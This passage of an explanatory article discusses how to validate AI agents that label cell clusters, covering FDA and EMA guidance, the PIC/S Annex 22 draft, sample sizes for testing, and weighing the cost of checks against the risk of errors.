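4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible, for example by testing it on 300 known clusters.
5. Carry out the plan.
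6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

According to IntuitionLabs, which advises drug makers on AI, the risk has two parts. One is the model's influence, or how much the decision depends on its output compared with other evidence. The other is the consequence of a wrong decision. If the company using the agent also counts T cells by staining, the agent has less influence and needs less testing.

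The FDA's draft guidance on AI covers evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. According to Mondaq's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, it does not cover drug discovery, so a laboratory using an agent to look for new drug targets falls outside it. The guidance was still a non-binding draft in June 2026. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also issued joint principles for AI in medicines development. These principles are general and, like the draft, recommend a clear context of use and effort in proportion to risk.

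The EU's draft rules for manufacturing are more specific. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, which European regulators drafted with an international network of medicines inspectors, concerns AI that can directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity in a medicines factory. Several of its requirements would suit a cell-labelling laboratory:

- An expert in the process sets the acceptance criteria before testing, and they must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.
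- The test data cover every relevant subgroup, in numbers large enough for adequate statistical confidence.
- Nobody uses the test data to develop the model, and the company logs who has access to them.
- If the model's confidence is very low, the company considers having it answer "undecided".
- After any change to the model or the process, the company decides whether to test again and justifies a decision not to.

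If specialists mislabel 2% of clusters, for example, an agent that replaces them would have to do at least as well. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 150 cases with no errors.

The draft would not let a factory use a language model for critical tasks, however well it scored. It covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. For less critical tasks, it allows language models if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. A company that relies on this review instead of testing the model fully must monitor the reviewers' performance as it would for any other manual work. The experiments on doctors suggest that this requirement is sensible.

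The ban on critical tasks may matter less for agents that write code. If a company fixes a script written by an agent, tests it and runs it without the agent, the language model is no longer used in production. The company would presumably validate the script like other software.

The exclusion may not last. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, argued in the 2025 consultation that companies should be able to use language models in critical tasks after rigorous evaluation. The EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert views and was still considering how to respond. According to Scilife, which sells quality-management software, the EMA's inspectors aim to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated on 19 October, still treated the annex as a consultation draft.

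None of these documents governs a university laboratory that labels cells for a paper, or a doctor who chooses a treatment for one patient.

### Matching the checks to the decision

Checking every result as thoroughly as a drug factory would is wasteful. A check is worth its cost if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of an agent's labels are wrong, and a biologist's review costs $150 per label and catches 70% of the errors. The review saves money on average when a wrong label would cost more than $150 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7), or about $4,300.

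In an exploratory analysis, a laboratory might use the labels only to decide which clusters to look at next. If the label for cluster 7 is wrong, someone loses a day's work, which costs perhaps $500. Saving the code, recording a checksum and looking up the CD3 genes would be enough here, and they take only minutes. If the laboratory then plans a $20,000 experiment on the cells in cluster 7, it should first have the label reviewed and check it with an independent method. The laboratory should check an old result again whenever it puts it to a new use, because the new use can change the risk.

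Suppose a patient has a blood disease whose treatment depends on whether the abnormal cells are T cells or natural killer cells. The formula is a poor guide here, because it could justify skipping a check if someone put a low price on an injury. It makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable error rate and add checks until the evidence indicates that the rate is within that limit.

If the limit were one wrong decision in 1,000, testing the agent alone would require about 3,000 independent cases with no errors, and few hospitals have that many cases of a rare disease. Agreement between models can't make up for the missing cases, because the models make some of the same errors, and a reviewer who misses a third of the errors can't either. The doctor should therefore rely on an established clinical test of the patient's own cells, such as staining for CD3, and use the agent's label only as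 a reason to order that test.
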